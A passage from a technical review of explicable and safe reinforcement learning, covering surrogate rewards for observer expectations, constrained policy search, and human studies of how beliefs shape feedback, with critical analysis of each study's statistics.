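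The simulations also don't show how much easier u is to learn than the full human model. Gong and Zhang don't report how many comparisons the artificial observers answered, and they didn't try joint learning on the same maps.

### Replacing the weight with a limit

The domain 3 agent did not follow the observer onto the sand because λ, the weight on explicability, was low enough. With a higher λ, it might have followed and got stuck, since a weight does not limit what the agent may sacrifice for explicability.

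Hanni, Boateng and Zhang (2024), in *Safe Explicable Planning*, set such a limit directly. Their agent looks for the most explicable policy whose return from every state is at least a fraction δ of the best possible return. In one example, an agent walks to a goal along the edge of a cliff. The shortest path earns 94 and the longest detour earns 90, so a δ of 90/94, or about 0.957, permits every safe route and excludes falling off. The rule works only where the best possible return is positive. If it is −10, a δ of 0.9 requires a return of at least −9, which no policy can achieve.

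Hanni and colleagues use "safe" to mean "not much worse than optimal", assuming that dangerous behaviour earns a low return. They also assume that the agent already has the whole human model, and they measure a policy's explicability as the return it would earn in that model. The agent therefore doesn't have to learn anything from people, but it does have to evaluate each policy under two sets of dynamics, while standard methods for constrained problems assume only one.

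Hanni and colleagues search through the policies directly. The search starts from the agent's optimal policy and discards any action that is certain to break the limit. It then changes one action at a time, always to one that is no better for the agent, and abandons a line of changes once the limit is broken. It keeps each remaining policy that no other policy beats in the human model. There can be several, since one policy may be better from some starting states and worse from others. They prove that the search finds all of them. They also offer a greedy search that finds only one, by repeatedly accepting changes that increase the return in the human model and respect the limit.

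Even a small cliff world, with 16 squares to decide about and four possible moves in each, has 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, policies. At a δ of 0.90, the full search examined about 149,000 of them in 90 minutes and found three. The greedy search examined 19 and took less than a second. For larger maps, Hanni and colleagues grouped similar states and made the agent choose the same action throughout each group.

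The resulting behaviour was usually a compromise between the agent's optimal policy and what the artificial observer expected. On the cliff, the agent kept some distance from the edge, but less than the observer expected. In a cave with a monster, the optimal policy was to collect two coins while staying close to the monster, but the observer expected the agent to keep away and collect only one. With a δ of 0.90, the agent took a longer route and collected both coins while keeping a cautious distance from the monster.

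Hanni and colleagues also had a real MOVO robot, which has arms on a mobile base, bring a napkin to a table where a vase of water blocked its reach. The robot's own best plan was to leave the napkin beside the vase, far from the user. At a δ of 0.85, it drove around to the user's side and put the napkin next to the plate. At 0.80, it moved the vase out of the way first. The researchers assumed what the user expected and built that into the human model, and nobody rated the result.

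### Safe explicable policy search

The successor, *Safe Explicable Policy Search*, combines a limit with the surrogate reward. Hanni and colleagues first released it as a preprint in March 2025. They thank anonymous reviewers in the newest version, but the preprint record lists no conference or journal.

Hanni and colleagues first explain how an agent can go wrong by maximising a weighted sum of task return and explicability. Suppose explicability has a weight λ of 2, and a robot can either finish its task, for a return of 10 and an explicability score of −6, or abandon it, for a return of 0 and a score of −0.5. Finishing totals −2 and abandoning totals −1, so the robot abandons the task. Subtracting a weighted safety cost from the sum has the same weakness, because enough explicability can compensate for entering a dangerous area. Limiting only the safety cost protects people but still allows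 the robot to neglect its work. A designer could find weights that avoid these outcomes in one task, but the same weights might fail in the next.

Their agent therefore maximises only the total surrogate reward, subject to two limits:

- its expected task return, from r_A, must be at least d_0;
- its expected safety cost must be at most d_1.

The safety cost is a separate function that, for example, penalizes the agent for each collision. This is more flexible than *Safe Explicable Planning*, where a single return had to represent both safety and efficiency. Because u already contains the relevant information about the observer's beliefs, the agent can evaluate everything under the true dynamics. The problem becomes a constrained Markov decision process, which adds limits on expected costs and for which good learning methods exist.

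Hanni and colleagues dropped both entropy terms, so the agent concentrates on the most expected trajectory it can produce and no longer matches the observer's whole distribution. The drone that an observer expects to pass on the left of a tower 60% of the time would again pass on the left every time.

Removing the environment entropy penalises the agent for entering any place where outcomes are random, even if the observer understands the place perfectly. The entropy term had offset the low values that u gives to random outcomes when the observer knows the odds.

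### One update with two limits

The agent learns through constrained policy optimisation, a 2017 method that improves a policy in small steps while trying to respect the limits throughout training. Hanni and colleagues chose it because a robot that is safe only after it has finished learning may already have hurt someone. If x is the change in the policy's parameters, each update solves a simplified problem:

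maximise g·x, subject to

J_A + b_0·x ≥ d_0,

J_C + b_1·x ≤ d_1,

½ x·Hx ≤ ε.

J_A and J_C are the current task return and safety cost. The gradients g, b_0 and b_1 give the rates at which total u, task return and safety cost change with each parameter. The last line keeps the new policy close to the old one, because the gradients are reliable only near the old policy. The matrix H converts a change in the parameters into an approximate KL divergence between the two policies.

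When the current policy respects both limits, the solution has the form

x = (1/κ) H⁻¹(g + ν_0 b_0 − ν_1 b_1),

where κ sets the length of the step. The numbers ν_0 and ν_1 work like prices. Each is zero if its limit doesn't restrict the step and positive if it does, which gives four cases to check. The original method has a formula for only one limit, so Hanni and colleagues derived one for two. They also tried a general-purpose solver, but it failed to produce solutions in a reasonable time.

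A hypothetical policy with two parameters illustrates the formula. Suppose H is the identity matrix, the step has length at most 1, and g is (1, 0), so increasing the first parameter makes the agent more explicable. Let b_0 be (−1, 1), so increasing the first parameter also lowers the task return, while increasing the second raises it. Neither parameter affects safety. If the task return were well above its minimum, the best step would be (1, 0). If it is exactly at the minimum, ν_0 becomes 0.5 and the best step is (0.71, 0.71). This step keeps the task return the same and achieves 71% of the gain in explicability that (1, 0) would give.

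Estimated gradients contain errors, so a step sometimes breaks a limit. The agent then temporarily ignores u and takes the step that best reduces the violation. If it has broken both limits, it combines the two corrections. Hanni and colleagues note that the method guarantees safety only on average, so a single run can still exceed a limit. They also warn that the two limits can conflict. No policy then satisfies both, and the designer has to accept a lower task return.

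### Hazards, buttons and a glass of water

Hanni and colleagues tested the method in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks for research on safe learning. They averaged the results over eight training runs.

In the PointGoal task, a robot had to reach a goal without entering hazardous areas. The artificial observer didn't know about the hazards but thought some boxes were fragile. An agent that maximised only the task reward took the shortest path and pushed a box aside. Agents that maximised either u alone or r_A + λu with λ = 2 avoided the boxes but drove through the hazards. An agent using the new method avoided both the boxes and the hazards.

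This comparison is weak evidence about the quality of the new method, because only the new method's agent received any information about the hazards, so the others had no reason to avoid them. The others also used a different learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation. That may explain why, according to Hanni and colleagues, the new method did better than the others on both r_A and u, even though two of the others had nothing else to maximise. The agent with the weighted sum is close to the comparison missing from Gong and Zhang's tests, but Hanni and colleagues treat that agent as explicable policy search itself and didn't run a version with the entropy terms.

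The PointButton task allows a fairer comparison, because every agent used constrained policy optimisation and had the same safety limit. A robot had to reach a goal while avoiding moving obstacles. It earned reward for pressing either of two buttons and lost some for moving away from the goal. The observer expected it to press both buttons first. Hanni and colleagues set the minimum task return at 0.0 and the maximum safety cost at 2.5. They then removed the limit on task return in two ways.

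| What the agent maximised | Minimum task return | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| u | 0.0 | Pressed the nearer button, then went to the goal |
| u | None | Pressed both buttons, with a poor task return |
| u and r_A in a weighted sum (λ = 3) | None | Pressed the nearer button but wandered, with a poor task return |

All three avoided the obstacles. The results support using a limit, since an agent with r_A in its objective still performed poorly on r_A. However, Hanni and colleagues report only one value of λ for this task, and a better one might have reduced the difference. They argue that limits are easier to choose than weights because a return of 0 has a meaning in the task, but a designer still needs a good idea of which returns are achievable.

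They also tried the method on a UR5, an industrial robot arm, in a table-setting task with a few fixed object positions. The robot had to pass a cup to a user and could put it anywhere on the table. The user expected it nearby, but a glass stood in the way. The robot's own best plan was to put the cup beside the glass. When it maximised only u, it reached for the expected spot and knocked over the glass (an empty plastic bottle stood in for it). With a weighted sum, it picked up the glass, set it aside and then delivered the cup. With the limit on task return, it gently pushed the glass aside, which took fewer movements. The test shows that the method can run on a physical robot, but it covered only one scene and included no user ratings.

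No one learned u from people in these tests. Hanni and colleagues assume the surrogate reward is given and leave a study with human participants to future work. Their u for PointButton is the engineered reward without the penalty for moving away from the goal. It therefore gives positive rewards for pressing buttons, so it looks more like a statement of what the observer wants than a log-probability of what the observer expects. The optimiser would have produced the same behaviour under either interpretation. By contrast, Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026) learn safe policies directly from feedback about preferences and safety, and tested their method with both real and synthetic human feedback, though the feedback concerns what people prefer and not what they expect.

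### Observers who never change their minds

The simulations show that the search can find sensible compromises when an observer has fixed beliefs and answers according to them. The researchers chose what the observers believed and how they answered, so the simulations can't show that real people are like this. The size of the effects also depends on these choices. For example, Gong and Zhang note that soft actor-critic scored well on explicability because they had made the false beliefs fairly mild.

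The simulations could also have tested artificial observers that depart from the assumptions. In domain 1, for example, an observer could become less worried about the pit each time the agent passes it safely, or could pick whichever clip looks smoother. Researchers could then measure how quickly u goes wrong as the observer departs further from the assumptions. Neither Gong and Zhang nor Hanni and colleagues tried this, so the only evidence on how u performs with less orderly judgements comes from studies with people, beginning with Gong and Zhang's study of a self-driving car.

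## Experiments with people

The case for a surrogate reward depends on the assumption that people's beliefs about an agent affect their feedback. Otherwise, there would be no misconceptions for u to capture. Three groups of researchers have tested this assumption, and Gong and Zhang tested whether people give higher ratings to an agent guided by u.

### Changing what people believe about the ground

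The most direct test of the effect of beliefs is a randomised trial with 211 participants, which Shaheen and colleagues published at the IJCAI-ECAI conference in August 2026. They gave every participant the same goal and varied only what the participants believed about the ground.

Participants helped an elf called Elfie plan a route across a grid to a cookie without falling into any holes. Each of the 20 maps had 72 squares and between 12 and 25 holes. The researchers computed the best policy for every map on both stable and slippery ground. Elfie always moves as intended on stable ground, but on slippery ground she has a one-in-three chance of sliding towards a hole whenever she is next to one. Each step scored −1 point, reaching the cookie +10 and a fall −100, so the best routes pass close to the holes on stable ground and keep away from them on slippery ground.

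Each participant worked with maps that showed either dry grass or ice and snow. They first rated how likely Elfie was to slip on two plans, one beside the holes and one away from them, and drew some routes of their own. These answers served as a baseline. The researchers then gave a random half of the participants the message that the ground was stable and the edges completely safe. The other half read that the ground was extremely slippery and sloped towards the cliffs. Everyone rated the risk of slipping again and then played three games, in random order, that collected different kinds of feedback:

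- in the comparison game, they chose between two routes;
- in the correction game, they dragged points on a proposed route to change it;
- in the off-switch game, they placed up to five obstacles, each of which stopped Elfie and made her replan from there.

Shaheen and colleagues scored the feedback by how close the resulting routes were to the stable and slippery ones. They measured closeness with dynamic time warping, which matches the points of two paths even when one has more steps. The score is the average of the distance from the stable routes and 125 minus the distance from the slippery ones. Someone whose routes are 20 from the stable ones and 100 from the slippery ones scores 22.5, and someone with those distances swapped scores 102.5. Higher scores mean more cautious feedback. The researchers converted the scores to standard deviations, so a difference of 1 is large.

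### How much of the change came from perceived risk

Because people were assigned messages at random, any systematic difference in feedback between the two groups must come from the messages. But a message could, for example, change how risky people think the edges are, or prompt them to draw the kind of route they think the researchers want. Researchers use mediation analysis to try to separate such pathways.

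The mediation analysis uses two regressions. The first estimates a, the effect of the message on perceived risk. The second predicts feedback from both perceived risk and the message. Its coefficients are b, how much feedback differs with perceived risk among people who read the same message, and c′, how much feedback differs between the two messages among people who perceive the same risk. The product a × b is the indirect effect, the part of the message's influence that passes through perceived risk, and c′ is the direct effect. To find the uncertainty in the product, Shaheen and colleagues drew 20,000 random values of a and b within the uncertainty of each estimate, multiplied each pair and took the middle 95% of the results.

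The table shows the effect of reading that the ground was stable instead of slippery.

| | Maps with grass | Maps with ice |
|---|---|---|
| Change in perceived risk (a) | −1.326 | −0.918 |
| Change in caution for each unit of perceived risk (b) | 0.448 | 0.356 |
| Indirect effect (a × b) | −0.593 | −0.327 |
| 95% interval for the indirect effect | −0.920 to −0.292 | −0.547 to −0.149 |
| Direct effect (c′) | −0.475 | −0.662 |

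Neither interval includes zero, so the message seems to have changed feedback partly by changing what people believed about the ground. The direct effects were also statistically significant. The two effects add up to about −1.07 on grass and −0.99 on ice. Perceived risk accounts for roughly 56% of the total on grass and 33% on ice, so most of the message's effect on the icy maps was direct.

The researchers found no significant difference between the three kinds of feedback. They conclude that a designer can't avoid the problem by, for instance, switching from comparisons to corrections. An indirect effect appeared in both visual settings, but the researchers also describe the relationship as invariant across them, which is a stronger claim than the data allow. The indirect effects differed by 0.267, and the interval for that difference runs from −0.641 to 0.102, so the effect on grass could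 be much larger than the effect on ice.

The estimate of b is the least reliable part of this analysis. The experiment didn't assign people a level of perceived risk, so those who rated the edges as dangerous may have differed in other ways from those who didn't. A generally cautious person might give a high rating and also like wide detours, without one causing the other. Adjusting for the baseline ratings and routes removes some of this difference, but perhaps not all. On the other hand, a single rating from 1 to 5 is a rough measure of what someone believes, and random error in it tends to make b too small and c′ too large. The true indirect effect could therefore be smaller or larger than the estimate.

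Participants may also have simply complied with the messages. The researchers tried to avoid this by describing the ground and giving no orders. Still, one message began with "BE CAREFUL!", and someone might respond by choosing a cautious route whatever they believed. That would show up mainly in the direct effect, though the same person might also raise their risk rating to match their route.

Participants never saw Elfie carry out a plan. This kept their beliefs from changing during the games, but people who use a real robot see what happens. Shaheen and colleagues doubt that watching would always correct a false belief, because a nervous user may keep stopping the agent before it can show that the action is safe. The sample was also narrow: 81% were undergraduates, and nearly all had ties to one American university. The two messages were much blunter than most real misunderstandings.

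The researchers also did not train a reward on the answers, so the trial shows that beliefs affect feedback but not how much an agent would lose by ignoring this effect. The participants were helping to plan a good route. The researchers did not ask them which route they expected Elfie to take, although u depends on that judgement.

### Beliefs about how competent the agent is

Someone who understands an environment perfectly can still misjudge how well an agent will act in it. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) studied beliefs about the agent's ability in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*. In their example, a car can take a short route along a cliff or a longer one well away from it. The short route is better for a car that drives perfectly, but a car that drives badly may go over the edge, either on that stretch or afterwards. Someone comparing clips of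 the two routes therefore has to guess how well the car will drive after training.

Knox and colleagues' regret model assumes that people judge each action as if the agent would behave optimally from then on. Dandekar and colleagues replace the optimal policy with π_belief, the policy the person thinks the agent will have after training. Their belief-based preference model is

P(1 over 2) = exp(αB_1) / (exp(αB_1) + exp(αB_2)).

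B_1 and B_2 are the discounted sums of the advantages of the actions in each segment, calculated for an agent that follows π_belief. The number α sets how consistently people pick the segment with the higher sum.

Suppose a risky action leads to a win worth 1 or a loss worth −1, and a safe action is worth 0. Someone who thinks the agent will win 90% of the time values the risky action at 0.8. With α at 1, they pick the risky clip 69% of the time. If the agent will really win only 40% of the time, the risky action is worth −0.2, and a person who knew this would pick the risky clip 45% of the time. The mistaken person's answers push the agent towards a gamble it will usually lose.

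It doesn't follow that people should always assume the worst, or the best. Dandekar and colleagues define the ideal belief as one that leads people to answer a given set of comparisons in the way that produces the best possible policy after training. If a person's estimate of one action's value differs from the ideal by δ, and γ is the discount factor, the agent's return falls by at most

δ / (1 − γ).

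With δ at 0.5 and γ at 0.9, the agent can lose at most 5. The proof covers single-step clips, answers without noise and a policy that stores a separate choice for each state. It also treats the values in the ideal belief as the true values for the trained agent. The limit is loose because it allows for an agent that spends all its time in the state where the person was wrong. A second version multiplies the limit by the share of discounted time the agent spends in that state. If that share is 2%, the agent can lose at most 0.1.

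The researchers then used artificial labellers to train agents on a grid of 49 squares with two cliffs. Each agent unavoidably took some actions at random, to represent clumsiness, and the labellers assumed a rate of random actions that could be wrong. The table gives the average return after training.

| Rate the labellers assumed | Actual rate 0 | Actual rate 0.1 | Actual rate 0.3 | Actual rate 0.5 |
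|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 0.1 | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 0.5 | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The correct assumption gave the best return in three of the four columns. When the actual rate was 0.1, however, labellers who assumed a perfect agent did better than those who assumed the correct rate. A larger error in the assumed rate didn't always lower the return more. For the clumsiest agent, assuming a rate of 0.1 was worse than assuming 0. The results support Dandekar and colleagues' claim that it is often a mistake to assume an optimal agent.

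The researchers used videos from a driving simulator to test whether real people's preferences depend on such beliefs. One group first watched a car obey the traffic laws and overtake safely. A second group watched the car drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no introductory video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving, but in one clip of each pair the car drove faster and left less room for error. In one pair, the car overtook a slow vehicle in one clip and stayed behind it in the other.

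Of the 259 people who took part, 146 passed the quality checks, and the researchers randomly dropped eight of these to leave 46 in each group. People who had seen the bad driving favoured the cautious clips more than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015 after correction for multiple comparisons). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If one person is drawn at random from each of these two groups, the chance that the one who saw the bad driving gave more cautious answers is 31 percentage points higher than the chance of the reverse. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

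The written comments make it more likely that beliefs about the car were responsible. Before the comparisons, participants in the two video groups described the skills the car still needed to learn, and GPT-4 rated the comments of those who had seen the crash as less favourable about its safety. But the researchers didn't test whether the people with the lowest opinion of the car also gave the most cautious answers. They also excluded 44% of the participants and used only answers given with extremely high confidence. Seeing the crash could affect who passed the checks and which answers they felt sure about, so the remaining groups may be less comparable than the original, randomly assigned ones.

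A low opinion of an agent may affect expectation comparisons differently from preference comparisons. Someone who has just seen a car drift across lanes will probably prefer that it drive cautiously, but may well judge the clip with more drifting to be more likely. If so, the same belief would push a learned preference towards careful driving and u towards careless driving. Gong and Zhang's noisily rational observer would not expect careless driving, but training could still build that expectation into u, because u is fitted to people's answers whatever their reasons. No experiment has yet asked people both which clip they prefer and which they expect, using the same clips, so how far the answers differ is unknown.

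### Feedback on the same step from an improving dog

Researchers had suspected years earlier that people judge an agent partly by its past performance. Some saw trainers give less feedback as training went on, though fatigue could also have caused this. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) designed an experiment whose results fatigue couldn't explain.

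People recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. After each step, they moved a slider between −50, for harsh punishment, and 50, for generous praise. The dog's behaviour was fixed in advance, so their feedback had no effect on it. In the first two of three rounds, some people saw the dog walk straight through the green squares, some saw it take a mediocre route that avoided them but wasn't the shortest, and some saw it take the best route. In the last round, everyone saw the mediocre route.

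| Behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean feedback on the first step of the last round |
|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 |
| Mediocre | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

The step was identical in all three cases, but people on average rewarded it when the dog had been bad and punished it when the dog had been alright or good. Feedback in the bad case differed significantly from feedback in each of the other two. Those two didn't differ from each other, so people don't seem to have punished a decline more than a lack of progress. MacGlashan and colleagues had told each participant at the start whether the dog was "bad", "alright" or "good". They don't state how many people took part.

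They concluded that feedback resembles an advantage measured against the agent's current policy. If an action is worth 6 and the agent usually earns 4 from that position, the feedback should be 2. Once the agent usually earns 8, the feedback for the same action should be −2. Their algorithm, COACH, uses each piece of feedback directly to adjust the policy and never stores it as a fixed reward. One of the researchers used COACH to train a wheeled robot to perform five behaviours, each in under two minutes.

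A function of the current state and action can't reproduce this pattern, because it gives a step the same value regardless of how the agent behaved before. For u, the danger is in combining old and new answers, because a person who has watched the agent fail for an hour may expect different things from it than at the start. Comparisons may be affected less than ratings, since a general rise in someone's standards applies to both clips in a pair, but expectations can also change in ways that reverse which clip they prefer. The first version of MacGlashan and colleagues' paper ended by suggesting research on how people's beliefs about an agent's policy differ from its actual policy, which is close to what Dandekar and colleagues later did.

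### A car on a sleety road

There is less evidence that people like the behaviour u produces. In the planning studies, people gave higher ratings to explicable plans, but none of the planners used a surrogate reward. Hanni and colleagues collected no ratings for the safe version of explicable policy search. Only the driving study provides such evidence, because Gong and Zhang learned u from people's answers and had other people rate the resulting behaviour.

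A simulated car is following another along a motorway when the car in front suddenly slows down. The simulated car can accelerate, brake, do nothing or steer left or right. Braking works well on a normal day but is much less effective on a road slippery with sleet, where the safest response is to change lanes. Gong and Zhang chose this situation because of the availability bias, people's tendency to overestimate the chance of things that come to mind easily. Most driving takes place in ordinary conditions, so they reasoned that people would expect brakes to work in sleet too.

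Fifteen people joined the training phase through Mechanical Turk, and one was excluded for failing a check. Participants first rated the importance of four features of driving on a scale from 1 to 5. Distance to the car in front had the highest average rating (4.57), followed by keeping to the lane (3.78), average speed (3.42) and speed relative to nearby cars (3.28). The engineered reward, which normally comes from a designer, was a weighted sum of the four features based on these averages.

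The participants next saw the car brake successfully in normal conditions. Gong and Zhang then told them that it was a sleety day and asked which of several clips best matched what they expected after braking. Of the 14 valid participants, 12 chose one in which the car slowed down effectively. This confirms that their expectations didn't match the simulator, but the cause is less certain, because they had just watched the brakes work and nobody had told them how slippery the simulated sleet would be. They might have answered from years of driving habit or made a reasonable guess based on the braking they had just seen.

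The same participants then compared pairs of driving clips, and the system learned u from their answers. According to the main paper, the researchers selected the pairs actively and based the method on which segment was more expected. But in the appendix, Gong and Zhang say that they picked the pairs by hand and that participants chose their "preferred behavior". If participants chose what they liked rather than what they expected, the study tested an ordinary preference reward.

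For the test phase, the researchers recruited 15 new people, told them that the road was sleety and showed them three cars. Eleven gave valid ratings from 1 to 10.

| Agent | Behaviour | Mean rating (standard deviation) | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicable policy search, with λ = 2.0 | Braked, then changed lanes | 7.6 (2.4) | 11.0 |
| Comparisons alone | Braked, stayed in its lane and came dangerously close | 5.9 (2.2) | 9.6 |
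| Soft actor-critic | Changed lanes at once | 5.0 (2.3) | 11.9 |

The explicable car's return was 0.9 points lower than soft actor-critic's, and its rating was 2.6 points higher. Like the zigzagging drone, the car follows people's expectations as far as it safely can and then departs from them.

Gong and Zhang report one significance test, an analysis of variance, in which they find a difference somewhere among the three cars (p = 0.037). They analyse the 33 ratings as if each came from a different person, but 11 people each rated all three cars. A test designed for repeated ratings would account for the fact that some people give high marks to everything. The evidence could then be stronger or weaker, depending on how each person's three ratings are related.

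The paper reports no tests between pairs of cars. A rough calculation from the published means and standard deviations, again treating the ratings as independent, gives a p-value of about 0.02 for the difference between the explicable car and soft actor-critic, and about 0.10 for the difference between the explicable car and the car that learned from comparisons alone. These values are not corrected for multiple comparisons. They are some evidence that people preferred the explicable car to one that ignored their expectations, but only weak evidence that they preferred it to one that followed only their expectations.

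Another difficulty is that the ratings may not measure how expected people found each car's behaviour. Gong and Zhang interpret them as showing which car people preferred. If people had rated expectedness, the car trained only on expectations should have come first. It came second, perhaps because raters could see how close it got to the car in front. The explicable car may have come first because a sensible driver would slow down and then change lanes.

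Soft actor-critic's low rating is open to a similar doubt. Raters liked it least, even though it earned the highest return under a reward built from people's own importance ratings. Gong and Zhang take this as further evidence of a false belief about braking. But the reward was a weighted sum of four features, and it may have left out something people care about, such as not swerving without warning. Raters who knew that braking was useless might still have disliked the sudden lane change. Asking each rater how well they thought the brakes worked would have helped to separate the two explanations.

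### Recovering what people want and doing what they expect

Shaheen and colleagues conclude from their trial that reward learning "must explicitly model the user's latent beliefs with rewards". Gong and Zhang had dismissed learning beliefs separately as unnecessary, but the two statements are compatible because they concern different aims. Yu Zhang is an author of both papers, and the later one cites the surrogate reward with approval.

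In Elfie's grid, someone who believes the ground is slippery expects a single step beside a hole to lose them about 33 points, so they will gladly take a detour of four extra steps. On stable ground, the detour only loses them 4 points. Suppose the ground is stable and an agent is learning what this person values. If it assumes that they know the ground is stable, it can explain their choice only by concluding that they dislike squares near holes or enjoy long walks. It will then take detours that the person would reject if they knew the facts, and it will carry the error over to other maps. To recover the real preference, it has to infer that the person is afraid of slipping, which requires representing their beliefs separately from their values.

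An agent that only has to match the person's expectations doesn't need to determine whether fear or taste explains the detour. Shaheen and colleagues' finding is therefore a problem only for agents that have to recover the person's preferences.

Gong and Zhang's position depends on a sound engineered reward. In their method, r_A keeps the agent from doing something dangerous because the user wrongly expects it. They argue that even a perfect estimate of the user's own reward should not replace r_A, because people can be biased or misunderstand the task. But designers increasingly learn task rewards from human feedback too. If the people who supplied the comparisons for r_A also believed that brakes work in sleet, both parts of the objective would favour braking, and the method would not correct the mistake.

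A single number per step also gives the agent too little information to explain its decisions well. Gong and Zhang acknowledge that their agent will sometimes override a user's preference and that a deployed system would need to tell the user why. "The road is too slippery for braking" is a useful explanation only for someone who thinks otherwise, and the agent can't tell from u whether the user does.

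*What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026) tests a learner with an explicit model of its teacher's beliefs. People taught this virtual learner a rule for sorting cards by placing one card at a time. The learner estimated what the teacher thought it already knew, using several models of the teacher, including some with common biases. When this estimate didn't match what it had learned, it told the teacher. For example, if the teacher seemed to think it had understood that the rule was about shape, it could point out that the rule might still concern the cards' fill. The analysis covered 30 people, each of whom also taught two learners that didn't model the teacher's beliefs. All three learners could make two statements at a time, so that the amount of feedback alone wouldn't explain any difference. People chose significantly more informative cards for the learner that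 modelled their beliefs. However, the task had only a small set of possible rules, and the researchers had specified in advance the biases the learner looked for.

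## What learning the full human model adds and costs

Gong and Zhang (2020) tried to learn the whole human model in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, two years before they proposed replacing it with one learned reward. Their method, GeReL, uses a person's ratings of a robot's behaviour to jointly infer the person's reward and their beliefs about the robot's dynamics. In their example, a robot vacuum cleaner cleans every room except the living room, where it would get stuck on the slippery hardwood floor. An owner who doesn't know about this problem gives it a low rating. A system that assumes the owner understands the robot would have to conclude that they want it in the living room even if it gets stuck there.

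### How GeReL interprets a rating

In GeReL, the person's reward for a state is a weighted sum of known features, such as the distance to a goal. The believed dynamics give a probability for each next state after every action. From a guess at both, the system can compute π_H, the softmax policy of someone with that reward and those beliefs. It then predicts how the person would rate a demonstration with n steps:

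predicted rating = highest rating × [π_H(a_1 | s_1) × … × π_H(a_n | s_n)]^(1/n).

If π_H gives the two actions in a short demonstration probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, their geometric mean is √0.36, or 0.6, so the predicted rating on a scale that goes up to 10 is 6. Real ratings vary around the prediction with Gaussian error.

The logarithm of this prediction is, apart from a constant, the average of log π_H over the steps. GeReL's ratings therefore contain the same information as the log π_H part of the surrogate reward u, but nothing that corresponds directly to log T_H. If a robot makes a sensible move and then slips, the slip does not lower the predicted rating, however much it surprises the person.

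Gong and Zhang describe π_H as the behaviour the person expects, but someone who rates quality presumably compares the robot's behaviour with what they think it should do. These are the same only if people expect the robot to do what they would consider best.

The system starts with a Gaussian prior for the reward weights and a Dirichlet prior, which is a distribution over probability distributions, for the believed outcomes of each action in each state. Exact Bayesian updating is impractical because every combination of weights and beliefs leads to a different policy. GeReL uses variational inference instead, which adjusts a simpler distribution q to approximate the exact answer. Leaving out constants, it maximises

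E_q[log probability of the ratings] − KL(q, prior).

The first term favours rewards and beliefs that explain the ratings, and the second penalises departures from the prior. For each update, the system draws samples of weights and beliefs from q, computes the policy for each sample, predicts all the ratings and moves q towards the samples that predicted well. Computing the policies means solving a planning problem for every sample in every update, whereas fitting u only requires adding up the values of u over two segments.

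Gong and Zhang also simplify q by treating the reward weights and the beliefs as independent. This makes the updates easier, but q then can't represent a conclusion such as "either they think the floor is slippery, or they think it is safe but hate falls".

### Reversed controls and wet robots

Gong and Zhang tested GeReL on a simulated grid of 49 squares, with a reward in one corner and a penalty in another. In one version, the artificial human believed the robot's "up" action moved it down and vice versa. They compared GeReL with methods including an adapted form of SERD, from *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (Herman, Gindele and colleagues, 2016). Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour, and the standard maximum entropy version assumes the person knows the true dynamics.

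| Method | Error in reward | Error in believed dynamics | KL divergence between policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeReL | 12.17 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Adapted SERD | 16.43 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| GeReL, assuming correct beliefs | 26.72 | 0.56 | 1.46 |
| Maximum entropy, assuming correct beliefs | 23.32 | 0.56 | 1.68 |

Both methods that assumed correct beliefs inferred roughly the opposite of the true reward. GeReL's error was about half as large as theirs, but 12.17 over 49 squares is still about 1.7 per square, when the two special squares have weights of 5 and −5. Its estimate of π_H was much better. Quite different rewards can evidently produce similar policies, so an estimate can be good enough to match someone's expectations but still be a poor guide to what they want. Results were similar when the artificial human had all four directions mixed up. The tests favoured GeReL, because the artificial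 humans had the kind of reward, beliefs and rating errors it assumes.

Gong and Zhang ran a study with people using a robot that fetches coffee. When it rains, the robot can get wet or use an umbrella, which may make it spill the coffee. They recruited 40 people on Mechanical Turk, showed 20 a humanoid robot and 20 a wheeled robot, and kept 12 valid responses for each robot. In the simulation, the humanoid was less likely to spill. Before seeing any behaviour, participants answered two questions on a scale from 1 to 5.

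| Question | Mobile robot | Humanoid | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much more likely is a spill with an umbrella? | 2.92 | 3.58 | 0.047 |
| How much do you care about the robot getting wet? | 2.83 | 3.67 | 0.027 |

People thought the humanoid was more likely to spill, when it was actually less likely, and they cared more about keeping it dry. From their ratings of seven demonstrations, GeReL correctly inferred that they cared more about the humanoid getting wet, while the version that assumed their beliefs were correct inferred the opposite.

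If the system assumes people know the true risks, it can get their preference between the two robots backwards. As a hypothetical example, suppose a spill subtracts 10 points. Someone who thinks the humanoid's umbrella causes a spill 40% of the time, and still approves of using it, must value keeping that robot dry at more than 4 points. If the true risk is 10%, the system infers only that they value this at more than 1 point. For the mobile robot, suppose they think the risk is 10% when it is really 40%. If they approve of the umbrella there too, the system infers a value of more than 4 points and concludes that they care more about the mobile robot.

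The study's small size limits the evidence. Neither p-value stays below 0.05 after a Bonferroni correction for two tests, and Gong and Zhang report no test of the difference between the inferred preferences. They also chose the true spill rates, so participants were wrong about this simulation but not necessarily about robots in general. Gong's dissertation later extends joint learning to preference comparisons and neural networks, using simulated people.

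### Beliefs inferred from people's own actions

Other researchers have inferred people's beliefs from what they do, rather than from how they judge a robot. Herman and colleagues' method, SERD, has three unknowns: the person's reward, the dynamics they believe in and the true dynamics. The person's choices depend on their reward and believed dynamics, and what happens next depends on the true dynamics. SERD looks for the combination that makes the recorded choices and outcomes most probable.

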